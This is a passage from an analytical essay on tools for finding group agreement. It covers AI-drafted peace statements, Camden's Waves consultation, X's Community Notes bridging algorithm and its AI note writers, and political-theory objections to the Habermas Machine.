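| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | Residents | 92% |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% |
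| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% |

On each side, support was therefore at least 90 per cent for every demand to world leaders and at least 84 per cent for every message to residents. Konya and colleagues withheld each group's figures because somebody might use them to sow division, so we can't tell which group supported ending the occupation least, or by how much.

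Participants also ranked the five demands. A demand earned one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on, with the three groups counting equally. The demand for a ceasefire and hostage release averaged 0.88 points. Since anyone who did not rank it first gave it at most half a point, at least 76 per cent must have ranked it first, on average across the groups (0.76 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.88). The participants therefore agreed on a definite demand about the most urgent question, not only on platitudes.

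However, Konya and colleagues warn that selecting statements for agreement favours bland ones. Any peacebuilder would find it hard to oppose "Recognise both sides' trauma", for example. The message about occupation and settlements, probably the most contentious in the table, has the lowest figure, which is consistent with their warning.

The final vote is a strong check on GPT-4's drafting, since people on every side could reject a statement that misrepresented them. But we can't tell from the vote whether they would have supported a different set of statements just as strongly. The project had no control group and did not compare GPT-4's drafts with human ones, so we also don't know whether the model improved agreement. The model helped most clearly by speeding up drafting, which the team estimates took hours instead of the months that negotiating such texts can take. This made several rounds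 possible.

Much of the agreement probably existed before GPT-4 drafted the statements, because it worked from answers that already had support in all the groups. But the participants had chosen to work for peace, so we can't infer much from their high agreement about Israelis and Palestinians in general. Konya and colleagues suggest that future projects could hold the final vote among representative samples, reached by telephone and in person.

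### Taking results back to residents in Camden

A trial in the London borough of Camden was designed to include a similar step. Camden was the first council to test Waves, a consultation method that the think tank Demos developed with Google.org funding. New Local, a partner in the project, says Remesh is also a partner. The consultation, on adult social care, ran from 22 September 2025 to 11 March 2026, according to the council.

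Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes four phases. First, more than 1,200 residents said what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. The organisers then randomly selected 41 of them to reflect the borough's population, and this group studied and discussed the subject in three online sessions. The ideas then went back to the wider public, and the 41 met again to consider the response and reach their conclusions.

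The third phase matters because agreement among 41 people can come from the process as well as from their views. They heard information that other residents did not, got to know one another and helped word the ideas. Some may also have silently gone along with the group. In the discussions without a human facilitator, between 83 and 93 per cent of participants felt able to share their opinions, but one noticed that two others "hardly said a word". Residents who took no part in the sessions have none of these reasons to agree, so similar support among them would suggest that the agreement extends beyond the participants.

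Suppose 33 of the 41, or 80 per cent, support paying more council tax so that more people can get care at home. With a sample this small, allowing for chance alone, support across the whole borough after the same deliberation could be anywhere from roughly 66 to 90 per cent. If 75 per cent of other residents also supported the tax, that would be consistent with the group's result. If only 40 per cent did, something in the sessions probably changed participants' views. The cause could have been a good argument or accurate information about costs, in which case the gap would not discredit the group's conclusion, but it could also have been social pressure or slanted material.

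The organisers could help separate these explanations by showing half of the wider residents only the proposal, and the other half the proposal with the main reasons for and against it. If support rose towards 80 per cent among those who saw the reasons, the 41 probably changed their minds for reasons that others also find convincing. If support stayed at 40 per cent, the agreement would seem to depend on having attended the sessions.

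The test works only if the proposals are specific enough for residents to reject. For the third phase, Camden Council asked people to spend 15 minutes reviewing themes that included quality of care, affordability and independence at home. Hardly anyone opposes good care, so support for the themes alone would be weak evidence that residents accept the group's choices between them. The respondents were also volunteers, with a £1,000 prize draw as an incentive, and people interested in social care were presumably more likely to take part. A random sample would be a better test of what the rest of the borough thinks.

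## Community Notes: showing what opposing sides both find helpful

Polis participants vote on whether they agree with a statement. On Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social media platform X, people instead rate whether a note is helpful, so they can give the same answer while disagreeing about the issue. Suppose a post claims that no European country lets 16-year-olds vote, and somebody adds a note saying that Austria has done so since 2007. A supporter and an opponent of votes at 16 can both rate the note helpful without changing their minds about the voting age.

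### From a proposed note to a displayed one

Volunteers, whom X calls contributors, write the notes. Most notes are a sentence or two long and link to a source. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. According to *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025), contributors earn the right to write notes once their ratings have helped decide the verdict on five notes.

Contributors rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and can tick reasons, such as good sources or biased language. X's software uses these ratings to classify the note as helpful, unhelpful or needing more ratings. Only notes classified as helpful appear under the post for everyone to see. The software updates the status as ratings come in and usually locks it after two weeks.

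Most notes never get a verdict. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025. Of these, 88.1 per cent still needed more ratings, 7.9 per cent had the status "helpful" and 4.0 per cent "not helpful".

### How X calculates helpfulness

X counts the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. Its core model predicts each rating with the formula

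predicted rating = *μ* + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's factor × note's factor).

Here *μ* is the overall mean, and leniency is how readily a rater calls notes in general helpful. The factors place raters and notes on a line, with people who tend to rate the same notes alike close together. The software is not given data on anyone's politics, but in practice one end of the line is mostly left-wing and the other mostly right-wing. The product of the two factors is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note's helpfulness is the approval that remains after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint. X displays a note when its helpfulness reaches about 0.40.

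Take two raters of average leniency, one at +1 on the line and one at −1, with an overall mean of 0.2. Let *h* be the note's helpfulness and *f* its factor. If both raters give the note about Austria a 1, then

0.2 + *h* + *f* = 1 and 0.2 + *h* − *f* = 1,

so *f* = 0 and *h* = 0.8, and X displays the note. If the rater at +1 gives a note 1 and the rater at −1 gives it 0, then

0.2 + *h* + *f* = 1 and 0.2 + *h* − *f* = 0,

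so *f* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.3, and the note stays hidden.

More support from the same side would not raise the second note's helpfulness. If 99 raters at +1 rated it 1 and a single rater at −1 rated it 0, the same two equations would hold, and its helpfulness would still be 0.3 despite 99 per cent approval. Polis gives small groups a similar near-veto because it multiplies support across groups.

These examples leave out regularisation, a penalty on large numbers that stops the model from reading too much into a few ratings. With it, the software looks for the values that minimise

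sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of the squares of *μ*, leniency and helpfulness) + 0.03 × (sum of the squares of the factors).

The penalty matters most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose ten raters, all at +1, rate a note 1. Without a penalty, *h* = 0.8 with *f* = 0 and *h* = 0 with *f* = 0.8 would both fit these ratings perfectly. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on factors, the software attributes most of the approval to viewpoint, giving *h* = 0.13 and *f* = 0.67. The note's *h* can't reach 0.40 until people on the other side approve of it too.

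Regularisation also lowers scores most for notes with few ratings, because the penalty stays the same size while the evidence grows with each rating. If we keep the raters' positions and the mean fixed, regularisation lowers the Austria note's score from 0.80 to 0.74 with two ratings, but only to 0.79 with twenty.

X adds rules to this core model. A note normally needs about ten ratings to appear, and X rejects notes whose factor is too far from the middle. X also uses separate models for some topics, languages and regions.

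### Whether one line captures the disagreement

A displayed note is fairly good evidence that agreement was found rather than created, because people who usually disagree independently approved the same text. They agree only that this note adds something useful to this post. Their agreement is also weaker evidence if the model is wrong about which people usually disagree.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether one factor for each rater and note is enough. They refitted X's core model with two, using 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. They interpret the first as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

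A note that cites a health agency might divide four imaginary raters like this:

| Rater | Politics | Trust in institutions | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With the same mean of 0.2 and no regularisation, a model with only the political line gives the note a helpfulness of 0.3 and a factor of 0, so the note looks mediocre but not divisive. A model with both lines gives it the same helpfulness but also a factor of 0.5 on the second line, which shows that people who trust institutions liked the note and people who distrust them did not.

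To test whether the second line is real, the researchers took a later, smaller dataset, hid 2 per cent of its ratings and had models predict them. The typical error was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three, so adding a second factor reduced the error noticeably, while adding a third barely changed it. When they shuffled the ratings at random, models with two factors predicted no better than models with none.

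They also estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine, then predicted how the same people would rate notes on these topics. The second factor reduced the prediction error more than the first did. People therefore seem to bring a second viewpoint to many topics, although this test doesn't show that the viewpoint is trust in institutions.

X rarely displays notes that divide raters along the second line. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically, X displayed 11.7 per cent of those that divided raters most along the second line, compared with 71.5 per cent of those that divided them least.

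Adding a factor for the second divide to X's model would not be enough to display these notes because, as in the example with four raters, their helpfulness scores were low whether the model had one factor or two. X would also have to change its rule for displaying notes. It could require approval across both divides, which would hide more notes, or across either one, which would display more. Andreou and Sirivianos don't say which rule X should choose, and the ratings can't determine which is better.

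### When displayed notes disappear

Agreement on a note often breaks down after X displays it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 13,202 of these (30.2 per cent) later lost their helpful status and disappeared.

Once a note appears under a post, many more people rate it. Contributors whose past ratings resembled the note writer's gave it more positive ratings after display, while those who had usually disagreed with the writer gave it more negative ones. The researchers estimated what would have happened without this change and concluded that the negative ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about politics or health, or came from an influential user.

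Some notes would have disappeared even without a backlash. A score based on a dozen ratings can reach 0.40 by luck and fall back as more ratings arrive. In those cases the agreement never existed, and displaying the note only showed it to more people, much as Camden planned to take the conclusions of its 41 residents back to the borough. X's current system has a waiting period during which provisionally helpful notes collect more ratings, so the share that disappears may now be lower.

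### Whether the system changes its raters

Bridging relies on ratings reflecting what people think of a note, but X gives contributors a reason to guess whether it will be judged helpful instead. In September 2022, X introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. Contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. A newcomer who likes a note but expects others to reject it therefore does better by rating it unhelpful.

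Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs of such behaviour in ratings from June 2022 to May 2023, comparing the periods before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the smaller side of the line fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and their average distance from the middle fell from 0.522 to 0.413. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well their viewpoint matched that of the note fell from 0.792 to 0.525.

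Alimohammadi and colleagues take these changes as evidence that people in the minority began to rate with the expected winner. But the ratings would look the same if people had started to judge notes more on their merits and less on which side they favoured. The comparison also has no control group, and a lot else changed at the time, including Twitter's owner.

An earlier change to the system seems to have had a similar effect. Until 28 February 2022, Community Notes displayed a note if at least 84 per cent of raters found it helpful, whatever their views. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the eight months before the switch to bridging and the seven months after it. Raters' positions formed two distinct peaks before the switch, which became less pronounced afterwards.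 The difference remained among people active in both periods.

The team also measured how contributors rated one another's notes, without using the model's factors. After the switch, the share of negative interactions rose from 0.320 to 0.390, but the negativity followed party lines less predictably. A measure of how neatly people divided into two hostile camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649.

There is little evidence that the notes themselves improved. Their average helpfulness score did not change significantly. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period and scored the later ones higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

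Both studies describe raters moving towards the middle, which Bertani and colleagues call a fall in polarisation and Alimohammadi and colleagues call conformity. Positions were already converging between March and September 2022, mostly before Rating Impact existed, so that rule can't explain the whole movement, and some of the later shift may be part of the earlier trend. For the same reason, Rating Impact is a weak explanation for the rise in negative ratings, although Bertani and colleagues suggest it.

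To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask a sample of contributors for private ratings that don't affect their scores, then compare them with the ratings they submit to X. If only the private ratings were partisan, the convergence would be manufactured agreement.

Raters who work together can distort the results more directly. In simulations on X's data, Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed as many as 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. They tested only the core model, without X's other safeguards, and X has since added protections. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X.

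### From merged notes to AI writers

Contributors often propose several notes on the same post, and none of them gets enough support. Supernotes, a system from 2025, uses a language model to merge such notes into one text that people with different viewpoints are likely to find helpful. In one example, three contributors had written separate notes about medical debt, and all three notes still needed more ratings. Its developers tested Supernotes on recruited participants, not on X.

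In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too. People would still do all the rating, and their ratings would be used to train the models to write better notes. X staff helped write the proposal, and X put much of it into practice that September by opening Community Notes to AI writers.

Anyone can build an AI writer and connect it to X. The writer receives posts on which users have asked for a note or otherwise questioned a claim. Before any of its notes go to raters, it must pass automatic checks on its last 50, including whether the links work and whether the text is abusive. How much it may then write depends on its hit rate:

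hit rate = (displayed notes − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes.

A writer with a hit rate of 10 per cent may submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may submit up to 500. Raters can see that an AI wrote the note, and their ratings count the same as they do for human notes.

Within a year, AI writers took over much of the note-writing. In the first months, eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes on display each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. By November 2025, the most prolific contributor was an AI (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). In May 2026 the news site Indicator reported that eight bots were writing half the notes, and complained that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, replied that people clearly valued notes from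 AI.

The largest AI writer now belongs to X's own team. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how this program, the Community Writer, works:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, using signals such as how many people have seen the post and how often its author has received notes before.
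2. Two versions of X's language model Grok research the post and draft up to three notes each. Another model picks the better drafts.
3. Further models reject drafts that they expect raters to find unhelpful or poorly sourced.
4. Once a note is out for rating, the program checks its ratings every minute. It deletes the note if the early ratings, sometimes only three of them, suggest that it will fail.

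Like the Habermas Machine, this system searches for text with high predicted approval. But real raters decide what X displays, and a contributor who dislikes the AI's wording can propose a rival note, which members of a Habermas Machine group cannot do.

### How AI notes compare with human ones

The best independent comparison is a field test by Li and Bakker (2026), *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI writer, built on GPT-5-mini and Grok, submitted 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts.

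| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed as helpful | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average score, counting only people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X displayed fewer of the AI's notes, but this may reflect timing more than quality. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so people had often written theirs first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than people's. On this measure, the display rate was 2.40 per cent for the AI's notes and 1.89 per cent for people's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

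People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating in 71.0 per cent of comparisons. When they preferred one, they chose the AI's 54.4 per cent of the time. Raters credited the AI's notes with better sources and less biased language, but were more likely to call them unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke.

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum, but the advantage is very uneven. In their model, it is 0.098 on the scale from 0 to 1 among neutral raters, 0.095 among left-leaning raters and 0.012 among right-leaning raters. In a version of the model that uses raters' exact positions, the advantage disappears at about +0.55 on the right, and raters further right prefer the human notes. Approval mainly from the left and centre is less useful under bridging than the same amount spread evenly.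 The AI also relied more on outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, which may have made its notes less convincing to people who distrust the mainstream media, although the study didn't test this.

Miller and colleagues report much stronger results for the Community Writer. During four weeks in June 2026, it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X displayed, while using only 22 per cent of contributors' ratings. By the first two figures, its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as everybody else's ((52/41) / (48/59) = 1.56). It succeeded partly because it chose posts on which a note was likely to win approval, and it used few ratings partly because failing notes were deleted early. The comparison doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the posts, and the researchers were evaluating their own product.

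Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026, and in June, no human had proposed a note for 42 per cent of the posts that displayed one. They infer that people saw the AI's note, liked it and did not want to write another. That may be true of some people, but others may never have looked at the post, or may have stopped writing notes because a bot had usually written one already.

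A rough calculation suggests that AI notes have replaced some human ones. If the Community Writer's share was still 52 per cent in September 2026, everyone else produced 1.86 × 0.48 = 0.89 times as many displayed notes as a year earlier. Other AI writers produced some of these, so the number written by people has probably fallen by more than a tenth. Humans remain important, because AI writers proposed no note for 30 per cent of the posts that had a displayed note in June.

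### True notes that never win over both sides

The notes that X displays tend to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID and vaccines that found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. Bridging's greater weakness is that it can leave out notes that only one side finds helpful, however good their evidence is. In the example with two raters, a note that one side rates 1 and the other 0 gets a helpfulness of 0.3.

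How often X displays a note depends heavily on the topic, as Andreou and Sirivianos found when they sorted notes by keyword.

| Topic | Share of notes displayed |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

People on both sides approve of notes that expose fake cryptocurrency giveaways, because hardly anybody defends them. Contributors may also write more bad notes about elections and immigration, so the low figures for these subjects don't prove that X is hiding true notes. But Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which looked only at accurate notes correcting false claims about elections and found that 74 per cent never won enough agreement to appear.

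Contested posts can also lack a note for anyone to rate. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 98,685 posts on which at least five users had asked for a note. Political posts were less likely than the others to receive one.

AI writers could close this gap, since they don't tire of hard subjects, but X's rules encourage them to avoid contested claims. When raters split over a correct note, the writer's hit rate falls, and so does the number of notes it may submit. The Community Writer also learns from past verdicts which posts to skip. It skips 83 per cent of the posts on X's largest list of questioned posts. Many of these probably need no note, but the program scores its choices by whether a post later gets a displayed note. By that standard, skipping a false claim about an election isn't counted as a mistake if raters would have split over the correction.

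In some languages, notes go unseen because too few people rate them. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 worldwide, and X displayed 7.76 per cent of Greek notes, compared with 10.85 per cent of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos calculate that the Greek figure would have been 11.68 per cent if Greek notes had received as many ratings as others. More raters would solve that problem, but they would not get a true note displayed if one side rejects it.

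Showing no note can also affect how readers judge a post. Earlier research cited by Andreou and Sirivianos found that putting warnings on some false headlines makes false headlines without warnings look more accurate. A reader who sees a post without a note can't tell whether nobody has checked it or raters disagreed about a note that was right.

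## When agreement counts as the group's own

Contributors to Community Notes rate notes without discussing them, which does little harm because a displayed note shows only that people on both sides found it helpful. A group statement that begins with "we" implies much more. Some political theorists argue that a group isn't entitled to say "we" after a Habermas Machine session, even if the draft is accurate and unbiased, because the members never talk to one another.

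### The objection, premise by premise

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agreement belongs to a group only if the members reach it by answering one another's reasons.
2. In caucus mediation, members never answer one another. They write to the mediator and read what the mediator writes.
3. Therefore, an agreement reached in this way is the mediator's product and not the group's.

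The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. They show at most that the agreement isn't the group's, and it may not be the mediator's either. If all five members of the voting-age group had written that schools teach too little politics, a sentence saying so would not have come from discussion, but the machine wouldn't have invented it. A critic could answer that five people with the same view don't yet hold it as a group, just as five strangers carrying umbrellas have not agreed that it will rain. That seems right, but it is an objection to the word "we", and the drafter would still have correctly reported that all five members hold the view.

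Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes a detailed case for the second premise. Participants do all their writing and ranking in private, so nobody has to defend a position to a peer or hear a peer's reply. Palomo Hernández concludes that an exchange of arguments can't explain why members move towards the group, and that the machine imposes an agreement by predicting what they will accept. "Imposes" is too strong, because the experiments don't show whether reasons, anchoring or a wish to be consistent moved members, and Palomo Hernández analysed the published design, not the tool in use.

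His other main argument is that deliberation can succeed without agreement. People may discover that they can't reconcile their positions, and whatever they then decide may be more legitimate because they tried. A Habermas Machine session can't end that way because it always produces a winning statement, which makes agreement a required outcome.

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but he has doubts about what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whom it includes morally and what idea of rationality it relies on. He connects these doubts to practical autonomy, roughly people's capacity to decide for themselves how to act. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, takes Volpe to mean that people lose this autonomy when they can't contest how a system represents them. On that reading, members need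 control over what others say in their name, and an hour of discussion before the machine drafted anything would not by itself give them that control.

Palomo Hernández makes the broader criticism that the machine leaves out the parties, unions and associations that normally connect a small forum with the wider public. A youth organisation or a teachers' union could collect evidence on votes at 16, campaign for years and hold a minister to a promise, which five strangers who endorse a paragraph and log off cannot do. This is a good criticism, but it also applies to many citizens' assemblies, and it is more about what an agreement can achieve than whose agreement it is.

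### What Habermas meant by agreement

Palomo Hernández thinks DeepMind's team misread Habermas when they named an agreement-finding machine after him. He quotes a 2022 article in which Habermas calls consensus "unattainable".

The dispute depends on the difference between having agreement as a goal and presupposing openness to it. When the opponent of votes at 16 argues that parents would sway young voters, she offers this as a reason that supporters ought to accept too. If she only wanted to get her way, she could threaten them or trade favours, which Habermas calls strategic action. Arguing presupposes that she is open to agreement, but she doesn't have to expect it, and the argument hasn't failed if no one is convinced.

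Palomo Hernández, drawing on the political theorist Patchen Markell, adds that Habermas makes a strong claim about the process and only a weak one about its result. A conclusion that people reach through good deliberation is presumed rational until somebody finds a better argument. Participants may also challenge the rules of the discussion.

The Habermas Machine instead searches for the text with the highest predicted agreement and doesn't need any member to be open to persuasion. In *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, Reber also thinks the machine has the wrong name, and that recent AI tools for democracy resemble sophisticated surveys more than genuine deliberation.

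This criticism applies more to the machine's name than to the machine itself. It even helps the defence a little, because if consensus was never the goal, a group that ends up divided hasn't failed, and its statement could report the division. Palomo Hernández also accuses the designers, Tessler and colleagues, of treating the final statement as the end of the debate. The experiments did stop there, but the team wrote in 2024 that views may remain plural after deliberation, and that any real use of the machine should be part of a larger deliberative process.

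### Replies to the objection

Defenders can dispute the second premise, because members do see one another's reasons in the draft. Suppose the draft includes the argument that sixteen-year-olds work and pay tax, and an opponent writes in her critique that most of them do neither. The revised draft can then include her answer to the supporter's argument. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said that they had learned about other viewpoints (Tessler et al., 2026). But with a single round of critiques, the supporter can respond to her only by rating and ranking the revised drafts, and neither of them can check whether the draft put the other's point fairly. More rounds would help, because members now answer one another only once and only through the AI's drafts.

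People who argue through an intermediary also miss much of what happens in person. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines citizens in separate pods making policy by dealing only with a machine, and he denies that this is deliberation. He thinks friction between people is useful because disagreements and emotional responses help them understand what others value. He also criticizes the 2024 study for not measuring whether members came to respect or trust one another more.

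Tessler and colleagues concede that caucus mediation loses non-verbal cues and the chance to form relationships, and that a policy may be hard to put into practice if its supporters don't trust one another. But people may write more frankly when nobody can judge them for it. Nobody knows how much trust contributes to a good statement. A group could get both frankness and personal contact by writing in private first and talking before the final vote.

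Another reply accepts both premises but resists the conclusion, on the grounds that a text members can criticise and turn down isn't simply the mediator's product. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's outputs as proposals, which participants may refine, approve or reject. Each member can reject the winner by rating it "strongly disagree". The group as a whole has less power, because the published procedure always names a winner and doesn't let members vote for having no statement. Adding that option would be easy and would answer the complaint that the machine must deliver an agreement. But the drafter would still have agenda-setting power, because members could choose only among the statements it offered.

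The comparison with human mediators answers the first premise. At Camp David, the Egyptian and Israeli delegations accepted a text that American mediators had drafted and redrafted, yet few people would say that the agreement belonged to the Americans. The first premise is therefore too strong for bargains, in which each party need only accept the terms. But the critics are concerned with shared convictions, and the fact that human caucus mediators may also fail to produce those does not defend the machine. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that many of his criticisms apply to other organised forms of deliberation, and says that AI reproduces or worsens their limits. The delegations also knew who their mediators were and could ask them what they wanted, whereas one model could draft for thousands of groups and bring the same tendencies to all of them.

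Tessler and colleagues' idea of settled disagreement changes what members agree on. If a member endorses a statement as the fair outcome of a fair process, nobody needs to have persuaded her of its content, so the first premise doesn't apply. This works if the drafter states the disagreement in the text, as in "Three of us oppose votes at 16, two support them, and all of us want better political education." It doesn't work for a text that begins "We believe", because a reader will take that as a shared conviction even if the members meant something weaker.

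The first premise therefore holds for only some claims. A group can say "we reasoned together and came to this view" only if its members answered one another. If it says only "we can all live with this text", its members need to understand the text and be free to refuse it. If the statement only reports where people stand, it needs to be accurate, as a survey does.

### Views that people form when asked

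A survey measures people's views, but they may not have any until somebody asks. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people compared two bets with about the same average payout. One offered a very good chance of a small win, the other a smaller chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet when asked to pick one, but put a higher price on the second when asked what each was worth. A person with a fixed ranking of the bets would have favoured the same one both times. Psychologists concluded that people often construct a preference when they need it, and that how they are asked affects which preference they construct.

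Political views can form in the same way. Revel and Pénigaud stress that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences. They recall an old complaint from sociology that pollsters produce public opinion by demanding answers from informed and uninformed people alike. A participant with five minutes to write about whether 16-year-olds should vote may be thinking about the subject for the first time. If so, she has no prior view for a statement to reflect. A sceptic might then argue that a slanted draft is no worse than a good argument, since every view comes from some influence.

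That doesn't follow, because people construct their preferences from concerns they already have. Someone who prices a bet inconsistently still wants more money, and someone who has never thought about the voting age may still care about fairness or worry about her children. Some answers fit these concerns better than others.

Influences also differ in whether a person can accept them once she knows about them. If she learns that the argument about work and tax changed her mind, she can look at the argument again and keep her view. But learning that she changed her mind because she happened to read the favourable draft last gives her no reason to keep it.

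Palomo Hernández criticises the machine for treating preferences as already formed and only needing to be satisfied, when deliberation should help people work out what to want. This is a serious problem if some members form their views on the spot. The reward model treats a paragraph written in five minutes as the member's view and helps to choose a text that suits it. Reading that text may then settle what the member thinks.

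But many views are stable, and researchers can identify them by asking more than once and in more than one way. The invented ratings below run from 1 (strongly against votes at 16) to 7 (strongly in favour). The third column reverses the scale for the question about keeping the age at 18, so the numbers are comparable.

| Member | Before: "Lower it to 16?" | Before: "Keep it at 18?" | After the session | A month later |
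|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A has a settled view. B's answer changes with the wording and the day, so the most accurate report is that she has not made up her mind, and a minister might well want to know that. C had a settled view, changed it and kept the new one. B and C both give a 5 after the session, so a single rating taken then is not enough to tell them apart.

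In DeepMind's virtual assembly, opinions on Brexit did not change, while support for reducing the number of prisoners rose by 15 points. Most British people had heard years of argument about Brexit by 2023 and had probably thought much less about prisons. But the assembly's members rated each position only once before and once after, so we can't say how many of those who changed their views were like B and how many like C.

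### Agreeing on the issue without agreeing on the answer

People who disagree about what to do can still agree about what they are disagreeing about. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, call this meta-consensus and distinguish three forms of it. Members may accept that the values on the other side are legitimate, that the other side's factual beliefs are credible, or that a certain set of options is the right one to choose from. In the voting-age group, a supporter could admit that protecting young people from pressure is a worthy aim and still want votes at 16. (Tessler and colleagues use the term more loosely, for accepting an outcome because the process was fair.)

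Agreement about the options can make a vote more meaningful even if nobody's favourite changes. For example, a group of seven might be deciding whether to lower the voting age now, lower it for local elections first or keep it at 18, with each option losing to one of the others in a head-to-head majority vote.

| Members | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Lower now, Local first, Keep 18 | The same |
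| Two | Local first, Keep 18, Lower now | The same |
| Two | Keep 18, Lower now, Local first | Keep 18, Local first, Lower now |

Before the discussion, the last two members think a half-measure is the worst choice, perhaps because they object to having different voters in different elections. Suppose the others convince them that the question is how far to extend the vote, so that a small extension is closer to what they want than a large one. Local first then beats Lower now by 4 to 3 and Keep 18 by 5 to 2.

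After the discussion, all seven rankings are single-peaked, which means that the options lie along a line and each member likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. With three options, a ranking fits a given line if it doesn't put the middle option last. The largest share of members who fit one line is therefore

share on one line = 1 − smallest share of last places that any option receives.

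Before the discussion, "Local first" and "Lower now" each had two of the seven last places, so the share was 1 − 2/7, or 71 per cent. Afterwards, nobody ranked "Local first" last, so the share was 100 per cent.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) looked for this effect in deliberative polls. They found that people's rankings came closer to fitting a single line after deliberation, although agreement on the answer did not generally increase.

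A group statement could have the same effect. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a machine might write "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and that a later debate or vote could start from there. DeepMind's main measures would not detect this success. In the group of seven, everybody has kept the same favourite, so group agreement might not change, and experimenters could not tell from a high endorsement rating what the members had understood. To detect it, they would have to ask members to rank the policy options before and after the session.

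A drafter can manufacture this kind of agreement too. If a draft treats votes at 16 purely as a question of political education, members may stop discussing parental influence without ever having decided that it doesn't matter. Palomo Hernández sees a similar power in the choice of questions. For DeepMind's experiments, a language model generated questions from examples written by the researchers, who then removed any generated questions they thought might provoke offensive comments. One of the examples was whether to "further increase taxes for corporations", and the word "further" can suggest that taxes have already risen a lot. He accepts that choosing the questions isn't really part of the machine, which could also work on questions that participants choose.

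### How each tool defines the view it measures

Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists apart from the procedures that represent it. If they are right, each tool depends on an assumption about what makes a result representative.

| Tool | What it treats as the group's view |
|---|---|
| Opinion poll | The quick answers of a small, representative sample |
| Deliberative poll | What people would think if they had time to learn and discuss |
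| Polis and Community Notes | What people who usually disagree both approve |
| Habermas Machine | A draft that wins a simulated election and then a real one |

Different tools can give different results for the same people. In the Polis example with 120 voters, one statement had the most total support and another had the higher consensus score. Neither result is a mistake, so organisers partly decide what the group's view will be when they choose a tool.

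Revel and Pénigaud judge such representations by two criteria. The mirror criterion requires people to recognise themselves in the result. The reflective criterion requires them to have also weighed their own aims against other people's conflicting values. They think that all these approaches meet the first criterion but few meet the second, because they do little to invite participants to reflect. The Habermas Machine's critiques partly meet the second, since members have to think about a text that includes other people's concerns.

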